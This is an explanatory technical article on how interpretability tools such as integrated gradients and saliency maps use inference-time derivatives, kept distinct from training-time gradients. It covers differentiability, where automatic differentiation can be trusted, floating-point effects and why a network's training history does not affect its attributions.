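# Training-time gradients and inference-time differentiability in interpretability tools

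## Derivatives for training and derivatives for explanation

Gradient-based interpretability tools use derivatives to explain a neural network's output. These derivatives measure how much the output would change if the input, or some value inside the network, changed slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced one of the best-known tools, integrated gradients, which divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate what would happen if an experimenter replaced an internal value with its value from another run. Attribution graphs map the linear effects that lead from the words of a prompt to the network's answer. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, also uses derivatives. Both kinds of derivative are called "gradients" and are computed by the same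 software, but training uses the derivative of an error with respect to the network's weights, while interpretability tools use the derivative of an output with respect to the input or an internal value.

A network is a function F(x; w) of two sets of numbers. The inputs x might be the pixels of an image or the vectors that represent the words of a text. The weights w are numbers inside the network that training adjusts. After training, the weights are fixed and the network applies the same function, its forward computation, to every input. A unit's activation on an input is the value that the unit takes during this computation.

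The training-time gradient, ∂L/∂w, is the derivative of a loss L with respect to the weights w. The loss measures how far the output is from a desired output, and a training program computes the gradient to change the weights. Inference means running a trained network. The inference-time derivative, for instance ∂F/∂x, is the derivative of a chosen output F with respect to an input x or an internal activation, with the weights fixed. It doesn't involve a loss, and computing it doesn't change the network.

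Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used derivatives to explain an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They produced a saliency map by differentiating the score of one class, say "dog", with respect to every pixel of a given photograph. A large derivative marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. In a second experiment, they started from a blank image and repeatedly altered it to raise the class score, until it showed what the network responds to. Like training, this is a long optimisation driven by gradients, but as the paper notes, it adjusts the image and keeps the trained weights fixed.

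### One backward pass gives both

A network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights is enough to show both derivatives:

F(x; w1, w2) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Let w1 = 2, w2 = 3 and x = 1. The hidden activation is h = ReLU(w1 × x) = ReLU(2) = 2, and the output is w2 × h = 6.

The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output towards the input. It starts with the derivative of F with respect to itself, which is 1.

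- The last operation multiplied h by w2. So ∂F/∂h = w2 = 3, and ∂F/∂w2 = h = 2.
- ReLU had a positive argument, where its slope is 1. The 3 passes through unchanged.
- The first operation multiplied x by w1. So ∂F/∂w1 = 3 · x = 3, and ∂F/∂x = 3 · w1 = 6.

The last figure is the inference-time derivative. If x rises from 1 to 1.01, the output rises from 6 to 6.06.

Training also requires a target. Suppose the target is 5 and the loss is L = (F − 5)²/2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is F − 5 = 1, and the chain rule multiplies the weight derivatives by it, giving ∂L/∂w1 = 3 and ∂L/∂w2 = 2. These are the training-time gradients. They equal the derivatives of F here only because the error is 1. With a target of 4 they would be 6 and 4, while ∂F/∂x would still be 6. A step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves each weight against its gradient, to w1 = 1.7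 and w2 = 2.8. The output is then 4.76, much closer to 5.

The same arithmetic applies to larger computations. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) draws the whole computation as a graph in which the inputs, the weights and the target are all leaves. The forward pass stores a value at every node, and the backward pass computes the gradients at those values. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) notes that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the inputs. Training ordinarily does not need the gradient for the inputs.

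Bishop's textbook chapter *Neural Networks* gives the general recursion. The derivative at a hidden unit is the slope of that unit's activation function times a weighted sum of the derivatives at the units it feeds. Training starts the recursion from the error at the output. Computing how the outputs respond to the inputs starts it from the outputs themselves and carries it one step further back, to the inputs. The result is the Jacobian matrix, which contains one derivative for each pair of output and input. For a nonlinear network, these derivatives depend on the input, so each new input requires a new Jacobian, which predicts the effect of small changes only.

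Backward passes are popular because they take little computation. One could obtain ∂F/∂x in the example without the chain rule, by running the network at x = 1.1 and x = 0.9 and dividing the difference between the outputs, 6.6 − 5.4, by 0.2. The answer is again 6. But this takes two runs for every input, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) explains that the running time of the backward method, called reverse mode, grows with the number of outputs and not with the number of inputs. One class score therefore needs one backward pass, however many pixels there are. A training loss is also a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to millions of weights.

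### The same weights, set by hand

Now suppose someone set the small network's weights to w1 = 2 and w2 = 3 by hand, with no loss, target or training data. At x = 1 the output is 6, and the backward pass from the output uses the same multiplications as before to give ∂F/∂x = 6. The derivative must be the same because its calculation uses only the current weights and activations.

Automatic differentiation, the software that does this for real networks, works on the same information. It breaks a program into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines them by the chain rule. Baydin and his co-authors say that the record of those operations and of the numbers that passed through them is all that one needs to know. That record includes a weight's value but not how the weight got it. Bishop similarly allows a module in a larger system to be either an adaptive function or a fixed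 one, so long as it is differentiable, because derivatives pass back through it either way.

Different weights can produce the same function. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 6, the network computes 6 · ReLU(x), which equals 3 · ReLU(2x) for every x.

| At x = 1, target 5 | w1 = 2, w2 = 3 | w1 = 1, w2 = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output F | 6 | 6 |
| ∂F/∂x | 6 | 6 |
| ∂F/∂h | 3 | 6 |
| ∂L/∂w1 | 3 | 6 |
| ∂L/∂w2 | 2 | 1 |

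The derivative with respect to the input is the same in both columns, but the training-time gradients differ. Sundararajan and colleagues require this sameness of attributions and call it implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions. They reason that training may settle on either of two weight settings that compute the same function, depending on where it started, and that an explanation of the function should not depend on the starting point. Although their argument is about trained weights, it applies equally to weights set by hand. It does not apply to derivatives with respect to internal activations, which differ between the columns in the third row of the table because the two networks do different things at the hidden unit even though their outputs agree. These derivatives depend on the actual weights,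 though still not on how the weights were produced.

### Two meanings of "backpropagation"

The two derivatives are hard to keep apart partly because the word "backpropagation" is used in two ways. Strictly, it means the backward pass, a method for computing derivatives. People also use it loosely for the whole process of training a network by gradient descent, as in the standard phrase "a network trained by backpropagation".

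Textbooks have warned for decades that "backpropagation" is used in two senses. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) say it can mean either an efficient way to calculate derivatives of the training error or a training algorithm that uses them. They object to the expression "back-propagation network" because other methods could train the same network. Bishop splits each training step into evaluating derivatives and then adjusting weights, and uses the word only for the first. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville are the most explicit. In the "Deep Feedforward Networks" chapter of *Deep Learning*, they write that the term is "often misunderstood as meaning the whole learning algorithm", when another algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent, uses the gradient to do the learning. They add that backpropagation can also compute other derivatives, including those used to analyse a trained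 model.

Even careful authors switch between the senses of "backpropagation". Baydin et al. call it one of the most used training algorithms, but elsewhere in the same survey they treat it as a special case of automatic differentiation. This is harmless where everyone trains by gradient descent, but it matters when the network under study got its weights in some other way. "No backpropagation" may then mean either that nobody used a backward pass to train the network or that nobody can run one through it.

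### Fitting the tool itself

A third use of gradients in interpretability is to train the models that some tools contain. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a survey for newcomers to the field, describes a family of such methods called model distillation, in which a more transparent model learns to reproduce the network's outputs and the analyst studies that model instead of the network. Similarly, the transcoders used to build attribution graphs are sparse networks that learn to imitate one layer of a network.

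If the imitator learns by gradient descent, its training computes gradients with respect to the imitator's own weights. Suppose the imitator is G(x; v) = v · x, with v = 4, and we fit it to the little network at x = 1. The loss is (G − 6)²/2, and its derivative with respect to v is −2, so gradient descent increases v. This step uses only the network's output, F(1) = 6, and doesn't differentiate F, so F could be a lookup table. Saying that a tool "uses gradients" may therefore mean that it was fitted with them, that it takes derivatives through the network when in use, or both.

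### How networks get their weights

Gradient descent computes the training-time gradient and moves every weight a small step against it, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. It then repeats the process with the new weights. The common stochastic version uses one example or a small batch at a time, so each step takes little compute and is somewhat noisy.

Hebbian rules change a weight using only the activity of the two units it connects, with no error signal sent back from the output. *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) uses such a rule, changing the weight from unit i to unit k by η · y_k · (x_i − u_k · w_ik). Here η is the learning rate, x_i is the activity of the sending unit, u_k is the total weighted input of the receiving unit and y_k is that unit's output after competition with its neighbours. The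 weight grows when both units are active together, and the subtracted term restrains the growth. The final layer, placed on top of the Hebbian ones, was trained on labelled examples with an ordinary loss, so a network described as Hebbian may also have layers trained in other ways.

Evolution strategies treat the network as a black box that returns a score. The usual form, described in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), adds random noise to the current weights many times, scores each perturbed network, and moves the weights by the average of the perturbations, each weighted by its score. This procedure needs only forward runs, but it still estimates a gradient, that of the average score over the distribution of perturbed networks. That average varies smoothly with the current weights even where the score of an individual network jumps. "Trained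 without gradients" is therefore a loose description of evolution strategies, which avoid only derivatives taken through the network.

Genetic algorithms drop the gradient estimate as well. They keep a population of complete weight settings, discard those that score badly, and replace them with randomly mutated copies of the survivors. Some versions also combine the weights of two parents.

### The mistaken argument

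With these distinctions in place, it is possible to write down an argument that comes easily to anyone who has met gradients only as a means of training:

1. The tool uses gradients.
2. The training of this network did not use gradients.
3. Therefore the tool cannot be used on this network.

The word "gradients" refers to inference-time derivatives, such as ∂F/∂x, in the first premise and to training-time gradients, ∂L/∂w, in the second. To reach its conclusion, the argument would also need the premise that output derivatives exist only in networks trained by gradient descent. The hand-set network is a counterexample to that premise.

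The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between these two uses of derivatives. *Explainable Deep Learning* says that backpropagation-based explanation methods, including integrated gradients, evaluate gradient signals passed back "during network training", but this wording seems to be a slip, because the formulas that follow do not involve training. Its expression for integrated gradients contains the network's output, the input and a baseline (a reference input for comparison), but no loss or weight update. The survey also states that the trained network's parameters stay fixed during activation maximisation, which optimises an input to excite a chosen unit.

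Derivatives were used to explain classifiers not trained by gradient descent even before Simonyan and his co-authors published their saliency maps. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), by Baehrens and colleagues, defines an explanation as the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input and offers it for any classification method. Its examples include Gaussian process classifiers, support vector machines and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored ones and has no weights to train by backpropagation. The gradient for the nearest-neighbour classifier had to be estimated. When textbooks state a condition for using a gradient-based tool, the condition applies to the finished function. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), for example, Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind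 a classification, works with any network on top of the image features, as long as that network is differentiable.

The second premise is still somewhat relevant. People often choose evolution strategies because the system they want to train is discrete or has non-differentiable parts, and Sarkar and his co-authors list this first among the method's attractions. A network trained without gradients is therefore more likely than most to have a forward computation that blocks the tools. That obstacle would still be there if gradient descent had produced the same weights, because it comes from the forward computation.

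## What it means for a forward computation to be differentiable

A function is differentiable at a point if its graph has a single slope there. More exactly, the change in output divided by the change in input must approach the same number as the change in input shrinks to zero, whether the input increases or decreases. A network chains many operations, and some common ones fail this condition at certain points or have no slopes at all. For gradient-based tools, it helps to distinguish five kinds of function.

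| Kind of function | Example | What automatic differentiation returns |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable everywhere | f(x) = x² | 2x |
| Continuous, differentiable almost everywhere | ReLU(x) = max(0, x) | 1 if x > 0, 0 if x < 0, and 0 by convention at x = 0 |
| Differentiable almost everywhere, with jumps | step(x) = 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 for every x |
| Defined only on discrete values | f(n) = the remainder when a whole number n is divided by 2 | An error |
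| Random | f(x) = a class drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on x | An error |

A function is differentiable "almost everywhere" if the points where it has no derivative have a total length of zero, so a number picked at random from an interval has probability zero of being one of them. ReLU and the step function each have one such point, at x = 0. ReLU's slope changes abruptly there, and the step function jumps from 0 to 1.

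The remainder function accepts only whole numbers. No whole number is slightly larger than 3, so there is no small change from which to compute a slope. Using a formula that also works between whole numbers does not solve the problem. For example, the derivative of n² is 2n, which is 6 at n = 3, but moving to the next whole number changes the output by 7. Language models have this problem at their input, because each word or word fragment enters as its number in a vocabulary list. The model looks up a vector for that number, and gradient-based tools differentiate with respect to the vector instead.

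A random function can give different outputs for the same input, so the difference between two runs can reflect chance as well as the effect of the input. According to *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, the library marks random operations as non-differentiable and stops with an error if a backward pass needs to go through one. The probabilities used to make a random choice can still be differentiable, so an analyst can differentiate a language model's score for a word even though the choice of a word from those scores is random.

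### Why kinks matter less than steps

The small network from the previous section computed 3 · ReLU(2x). Its output is 0 at x = −0.01 and 0.06 at x = 0.01, and its slopes at those inputs are 0 and 6. Each slope gives the correct effect of any change that keeps x on the same side of zero. The only input without a slope is x = 0, where the software returns a slope of 0, which is correct for a decrease in x but not for an increase.

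If the step function replaces ReLU, the network computes 3 · step(2x). The output jumps from 0 at x = −0.01 to 3 at x = 0.01, but the slope is 0 at both points, as it is at x = 1, far from the jump. These slopes are correct because a small enough change in x doesn't affect the output at any of the three points. However, a slope of 0 doesn't distinguish an input whose value is near the jump from an input that never affects the output.

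Adding up the slopes over a range also shows the difference. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the ReLU network has slope 0 for half the distance and slope 6 for the other half, which adds up to 6, the amount the output rises. The step network's slopes add up to 0, although its output rises by 3. Integrated gradients adds up slopes in this way, so its attributions are no longer guaranteed to sum to the change in output when the output jumps.

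In a larger network, the chain rule multiplies any derivative passing back through a step function by zero, but derivatives can still reach the input by other routes. In 3 · step(2x) + 2x, for example, the 2x term bypasses the step. Automatic differentiation returns 2, which implies a rise of 0.4 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, but the actual rise is 3.4. A non-zero derivative therefore doesn't prove that the backward pass has captured everything the network does.

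Averaging over random noise can give a step function a nonzero slope. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1 to x before applying the step function, and average the output over many draws. Near the threshold, a small increase in x makes the noisy value more likely to be positive, so the average rises smoothly, with a slope of about 4 at x = 0. Evolution strategies add the noise to the weights instead. Sarkar and colleagues give the gradient of the average score as (1/σ) · E[v · f(μ + σv)], where μ is the current weights, v is random noise, σ is the size of the noise, f is the score and E means the average over draws. This is the gradient of an average over many perturbed networks. If the finished network contains steps, its own derivative through them is still zero.

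### When automatic differentiation is correct

Automatic differentiation has to return a derivative even at a kink, so PyTorch follows a fixed order of rules. If the slope exists, PyTorch uses it. At a kink in a function that curves upwards, such as ReLU, it uses the subgradient smallest in magnitude. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph at that point and never goes above it. For ReLU at zero, any slope from 0 to 1 qualifies, so PyTorch returns 0. For functions that curve downwards, it uses the mirror image of this rule. Otherwise, if the function has a value at the point, PyTorch extends the derivative from nearby points, which can give infinity, as it does for the square root at zero.

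Each of these choices is reasonable for a single operation, but together they can give a wrong derivative. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) discusses the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every input, so its slope is always 1. But at x = 0, both ReLUs are at their kinks and each contributes a slope of 0, so automatic differentiation returns 0.

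Kinks can matter even when they are rare in each operation, because one operation can send every input to the kink of the next. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) identify this gap in the usual argument that kinks are too rare to matter, in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*. Their simplest example is a function that always returns 1/2, followed by ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2, which has its kink at exactly 1/2. They also constructed two continuous functions that are each differentiable almost everywhere, but whose composition is not differentiable on a set covering half the interval from 0 to 1.

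Such constructions are unlike the operations that real networks use. The 2020 paper therefore defines a narrower class of functions, called piecewise analytic under analytic partition. The inputs of such a function are divided into regions, each with one analytic formula, meaning a formula that equals an infinite sum of powers near every point. The boundaries between regions must also come from analytic functions. ReLU belongs to this class, with the formula 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x > 0. One can differentiate the formula in each region and use the result throughout that region, including any part of the boundary that belongs to it. Lee and colleagues call this an intensional derivative. They proved that it always exists, obeys the chain rule and agrees with the ordinary derivative for almost all inputs. Automatic differentiation computes it as long as the library supplies a suitable derivative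 for each basic operation.

Libraries mostly meet this condition, but TensorFlow and PyTorch, for example, cannot differentiate √(x · 0). The function is zero for every x, so its slope is zero too. But both libraries compute the slope of the square root at zero as infinity, multiply it by zero, and return "not a number".

The proof covers programs that contain "if" statements, such as the step function, which returns 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise. By this standard, zero is the correct derivative of a step. Such a proof guarantees that the software finds the slope at almost every input, but the slope may still give no information about where the output changes.

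Automatic differentiation can be correct for "almost all" real inputs and still be wrong for every number a computer can use, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers and a finite set has a total length of zero. The 2023 paper demonstrates this with a program that contains a copy of the ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) trick at every machine number. The program computes a straight line with slope 1, but at each of those numbers automatic differentiation returns a wrong slope, which the programmer can choose.

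Automatic differentiation is much more reliable for ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues studied networks that alternate analytic operations, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, with continuous activation functions. They first assumed that each unit has its own bias, an adjustable number added to the unit's input. Under this assumption, they proved that automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative with respect to the weights and biases wherever that derivative exists.

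They also bounded how often the derivative fails to exist. With all other weights fixed, at most one value of a unit's bias puts the unit exactly on a given kink. Summing over all kinks shows that the share of weight settings without a derivative is at most the number of kinks divided by the number of values each weight can take. A network with a million ReLUs has a million kinks, and a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the share is at most about 0.02%. With 16-bit numbers, which have only 65,536 possible values, the bound exceeds 100% and is no help.

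Where the derivative doesn't exist, automatic differentiation still returns a limit of true derivatives at nearby weight settings, provided that the library's value at each kink is the slope on one side of it. The guarantees are weaker for networks without separate biases, which usually include convolutional networks because their layers share one bias among many outputs. In these networks, automatic differentiation can be wrong even where the derivative exists, although a similar bound limits how often this happens.

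Interpretability tools need derivatives with respect to inputs and activations, but these theorems concern weights. The results partly carry over to inputs in a fully connected network. Changing an input shifts the first layer's units in the same way as changing their biases, so the input derivative is correct wherever the network is differentiable in its weights. Elsewhere it can be wrong. For example, suppose each ReLU in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has its own bias, and both biases are zero. At x = 0 the network is not differentiable in the biases, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the software returns an input derivative of 0 when the true slope is 1.

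The theorems also assume that the backward pass makes no rounding errors. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) tested how much the slope used at the kink matters in practice. They drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. For each one, they ran backpropagation on the MNIST handwritten digits, once with a slope of 0 and once with a slope of 1.

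| Precision | Weight settings where the choice changed a result |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% |
| 64 bits | 0% |

The percentages are high partly because a setting counted if the choice of slope at the kink mattered anywhere in the dataset. At 32 bits, the choice affected few batches of images, though it changed the gradients in those batches a lot. The cause was rounding, which turns very small values into exact zeros and so puts more units on their kinks. In a separate training run, two copies of a network with different slopes at the kink stayed identical for 64 steps and began to differ at step 65, when the input to one ReLU was exactly zero. These experiments measured training-time gradients, but a backward pass to the input uses the same slopes at the kinks. For a ReLU network that runs in 16 bits, an analyst can check for this effect by repeating the backward pass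 in 64 bits.

### The derivative belongs to an idealised function

Rounding raises a more basic problem for the definition of differentiability. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 1 that can be represented is about 1.00000012. The computer rounds any number between them to one or the other, so a small enough change in the input has no effect. Strictly speaking, every network run on a digital computer computes a step function with very small steps, and its derivative is zero wherever it exists.

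Automatic differentiation applies rules from calculus to each operation, rather than measuring the computer's outputs at neighbouring inputs. For a multiplication by 2, the rule gives a slope of 2, whatever rounding happens afterwards. Apart from rounding in the backward pass, the result is the derivative of the function the network would compute if its arithmetic were exact.

This derivative is useful when the idealised function closely follows the computer's function. For example, when the output of the small ReLU network rose from 6 to 6.06, the rounding errors were about 100,000 times smaller than the rise. In practice, a network counts as differentiable if its idealised function has informative slopes and rounding is negligible over the changes the analyst cares about. A network of step functions fails the first condition because its idealised function is flat.

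A network can also fail to be differentiable because its computation depends on rounding. In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster describes networks with three layers of weights and no activation functions. With exact arithmetic, each network would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Foerster scaled the activations down to around 10⁻³⁸, where 32-bit arithmetic is no longer linear.

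Let m be the smallest normal positive number in this format, 2⁻¹²⁶. Some software, including TensorFlow at the time, replaces any nonzero result closer to zero than m with zero. The exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. If the software adds 2.5m and −1.6m first, it gets 0.9m, replaces that with zero, and ends with m. If it adds −1.6m and m first, it gets −0.6m, replaces that with zero, and ends with 2.5m. This rounding to zero can serve as an activation function.

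Automatic differentiation ignores this effect, so Foerster used evolution strategies to find weights that exploit it. The resulting network reached 96.7% test accuracy on MNIST, compared with 92% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The evolved network's idealised function is linear, so its derivative with respect to the pixels is the same for every image, as a saliency map based on it would be. The derivative is easy to compute and generally non-zero, but it describes the idealised function rather than the one the computer runs, so the map would leave out the nonlinear behaviour that raised the accuracy.

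Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, proved that the mismatch between a network's outputs and its computed gradients can be almost total. For nearly any choice of outputs and, separately, of gradients over a wide range of machine-representable inputs, some network produces those outputs while automatic differentiation returns those gradients. For example, a network can do its task perfectly while its computed gradient is zero everywhere. The result holds for ReLU and several other standard activation functions, and it needs only seven layers for common floating-point formats of 16 bits or more.

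The construction adds two networks together. One produces the chosen outputs but multiplies its gradients by such small weights that they round to zero. The other always outputs zero, but its backward pass produces the chosen gradients. Both contain units that detect each possible input individually, so the combined network would be enormous for images or text. Such a network would have to be built deliberately, so the proof is no evidence that ordinary trained networks have misleading gradients. But it rules out any general guarantee that a gradient computed in floating-point arithmetic describes the outputs. Park and colleagues suggest that a designer could deliberately manipulate gradients to protect a network against attacks that rely on them.

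Rounding also slightly limits implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with equal outputs receive equal attributions. A program can apply two weight matrices in sequence, or multiply them in advance and apply the product. Park and colleagues point out that rounding in the backward pass can give the two versions different gradients even when they compute the same function.

### How a network was trained and whether it has a usable derivative

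A derivative is usable here if its values are informative and the idealised function it comes from closely matches what the computer does. Some models trained by gradient descent have usable derivatives and some don't, and the same is true of models whose weights were set in other ways.

| | Usable derivative | No usable derivative |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with gradients** | An ordinary ReLU image classifier | A spiking network trained with surrogate gradients |
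| **Trained without gradients through the network** | The Hebbian layers of SoftHebb | The integer-only language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained by evolution strategies |

Spiking networks contain step functions because each unit either emits a pulse or does not. To train one by gradient descent, the programmer replaces the step's zero slope with the slope of a smooth curve during the backward pass. This surrogate gradient changes the weights, but the trained network still emits all-or-nothing pulses, so its true derivative through them is zero. SoftHebb, the Hebbian method of Journé and colleagues, is the opposite case, because the forward computation of its Hebbian layers has slopes that a backward pass can use. Foerster's evolved network belongs in the same cell as the integer language model. Automatic differentiation runs through Foerster's network without an error, but the derivative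 it returns omits the rounding the network depends on.

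## What integrated gradients requires of a network

A derivative describes a network only near one input, and an output can depend on a pixel whose derivative there is almost zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found this problem in the image classifier Inception. It labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large derivatives were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966. The researchers then raised the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero to normal. For most of them, the score levelled off at about a fifth of normal brightness. Beyond that point the derivatives are small, even for the pixels that had raised the score. Integrated gradients therefore combines derivatives from the whole range of brightness.

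### The formula

For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to the i-th part of the input is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The baseline is an input with nothing to explain, such as a black image, or vectors of zeros in place of words. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline at α = 0 to the input at α = 1. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the input photograph at 30% brightness. The integral averages the derivative with respect to x_i over this path.

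Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by x_i − x′_i, the difference between this part of the input and its baseline value, to get the change in output attributed to it. Any part of the input that equals its baseline value therefore gets an attribution of zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a blackbird image with a black baseline, where the bird's black pixels get no credit even if the classifier relies on them.

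Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the method with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the local gradient attributes none of the rise to x. Along the path from baseline to input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope, 1/2, by the distance, 2, which gives x an attribution of 1.

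A computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. In this example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 points give 0.993. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the average within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tested a variant of the method on 100 synthetic features and found that the error shrank in proportion to 1/m.

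### When the attributions add up

If the attributions account for the whole change in output, they should sum to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness. To derive it, let g(α) be the output at each point of the path. The chain rule gives

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). An analyst can check this on any network by running it at the baseline and the input and comparing the difference in outputs with the sum. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more points if the two disagree.

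Completeness depends on weighting all points on the path equally. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers versions that weight some parts of the path more than others, and these generally lose completeness. In the example above, a weight of 2α would reduce the attribution from 1 to 0.5, because the output rises early in the path, where the weight is small.

The 2017 paper states completeness for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere". A footnote defines this as requiring the function F to be continuous everywhere and its partial derivatives to be integrable. By integrable, the footnote means that the points where the derivatives are discontinuous have measure zero, which generalizes zero length, area or volume. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions) and pooling operations meet the condition, according to the footnote.

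This condition concerns only F, not a loss, a training set or a rule for changing weights, so one could check it for a formula on paper. For a given explanation, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* requires F to be smooth only along the path, so a jump at x = 5 doesn't matter for a path from x = 0 to x = 1.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes completeness as a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset or architecture. The theorem does hold regardless of the dataset, but the architecture matters because a network of step functions can fail to meet the theorem's condition.

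### Why the training history drops out

The first section gave an argument that gradient-based tools fail on networks trained without gradients. For integrated gradients, the opposite conclusion follows from two premises:

1. The attributions depend only on the input, the baseline and the function F.
2. A network's training history is not part of F.
3. Therefore two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions for the same input and baseline, however they were trained.

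The first premise comes from the formula. The input and baseline determine the points on the path, and F determines the derivatives at those points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, similarly explain that the method is implementation invariant because it uses only the gradient of F. *Causal Integrated Gradients* proves the property for its own variant in the same way, and adds that both networks must be compared under the same explanation setup. For ordinary integrated gradients, this means the same baseline and path.

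Some attribution methods do not satisfy the first premise. DeepLIFT, for example, replaces slopes with ratios of the changes between baseline and input, and multiplies these ratios from layer to layer. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients on two networks:

- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The inner sums differ when x1 is below 1, but the outer ReLU then returns zero in both cases, so the outputs are always equal. The attributions to x1 and x2 for the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0) are as follows.

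| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

In network A, the inner sum rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 1/2 at the outer ReLU. In network B, the inner sum rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. If one training method produced A and another produced B, DeepLIFT would give two different explanations of the same behaviour.

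The second premise follows from the definition of a function as a rule that assigns an output to each input. Training usually determines which function a network computes, so networks trained in different ways will usually have different attributions, but only because they compute different functions.

Training can still affect the analyst's choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero. For text they use the all-zero vector, partly because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. That may not be true of word vectors produced by a different method. The formula would still work with the zero vector, but the analyst would need another reason to treat it as the absence of a word.

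### A method from economics

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley set out the mathematics behind integrated gradients in *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a 1974 book on game theory. Economists have used it to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. In that case, F gives the total cost as a function of each participant's demand, the baseline is zero demand, and the attributions are the participants' shares of the cost.

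Suppose two participants demand q1 = 1 and q2 = 3, and the cost is (q1 + q2)², or 16. At full demand, one more unit costs about 8. Charging both participants 8 per unit would raise 32, twice the cost. The Aumann–Shapley method instead averages the cost of an extra unit as both demands grow in proportion from zero. The average is 4 per unit, so the participants pay 4 and 12, which add up to 16.

Cost sharing involves no training. A given cost function yields the same shares whether it comes from engineering estimates or a price list. Sundararajan and colleagues note that researchers in this literature take implementation invariance for granted because they work with cost functions directly in their mathematical form.

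A limit of the analogy with economics led to an error in the 2017 paper. The paper drew on a theorem about cost sharing to claim that path methods, which integrate derivatives along a path from baseline to input, are the only methods with four properties: completeness, implementation invariance, zero credit for inputs that F ignores, and linearity. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

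Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to networks. It assumes that costs never fall when demand rises, that the cost function has continuous slopes and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, its slopes can change abruptly, and its attributions can be negative. Under these looser conditions, paths that double back on themselves, which the original theorem rules out, also satisfy the four properties. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if F never decreases on the way from baseline to input.

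The error affected only the claim that no other kind of method has the four properties. Integrated gradients still has them. The mismatch that Lundstrom and colleagues found was between two classes of function and did not involve how networks are trained.

### Where "almost everywhere" is too weak

A step function has a slope of 0 everywhere except at the jump, so integrating its slope gives 0 even when the output changes. For F(x) = step(x − 0.5), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, integrated gradients gives an attribution of 0, even though the output rises by 1.

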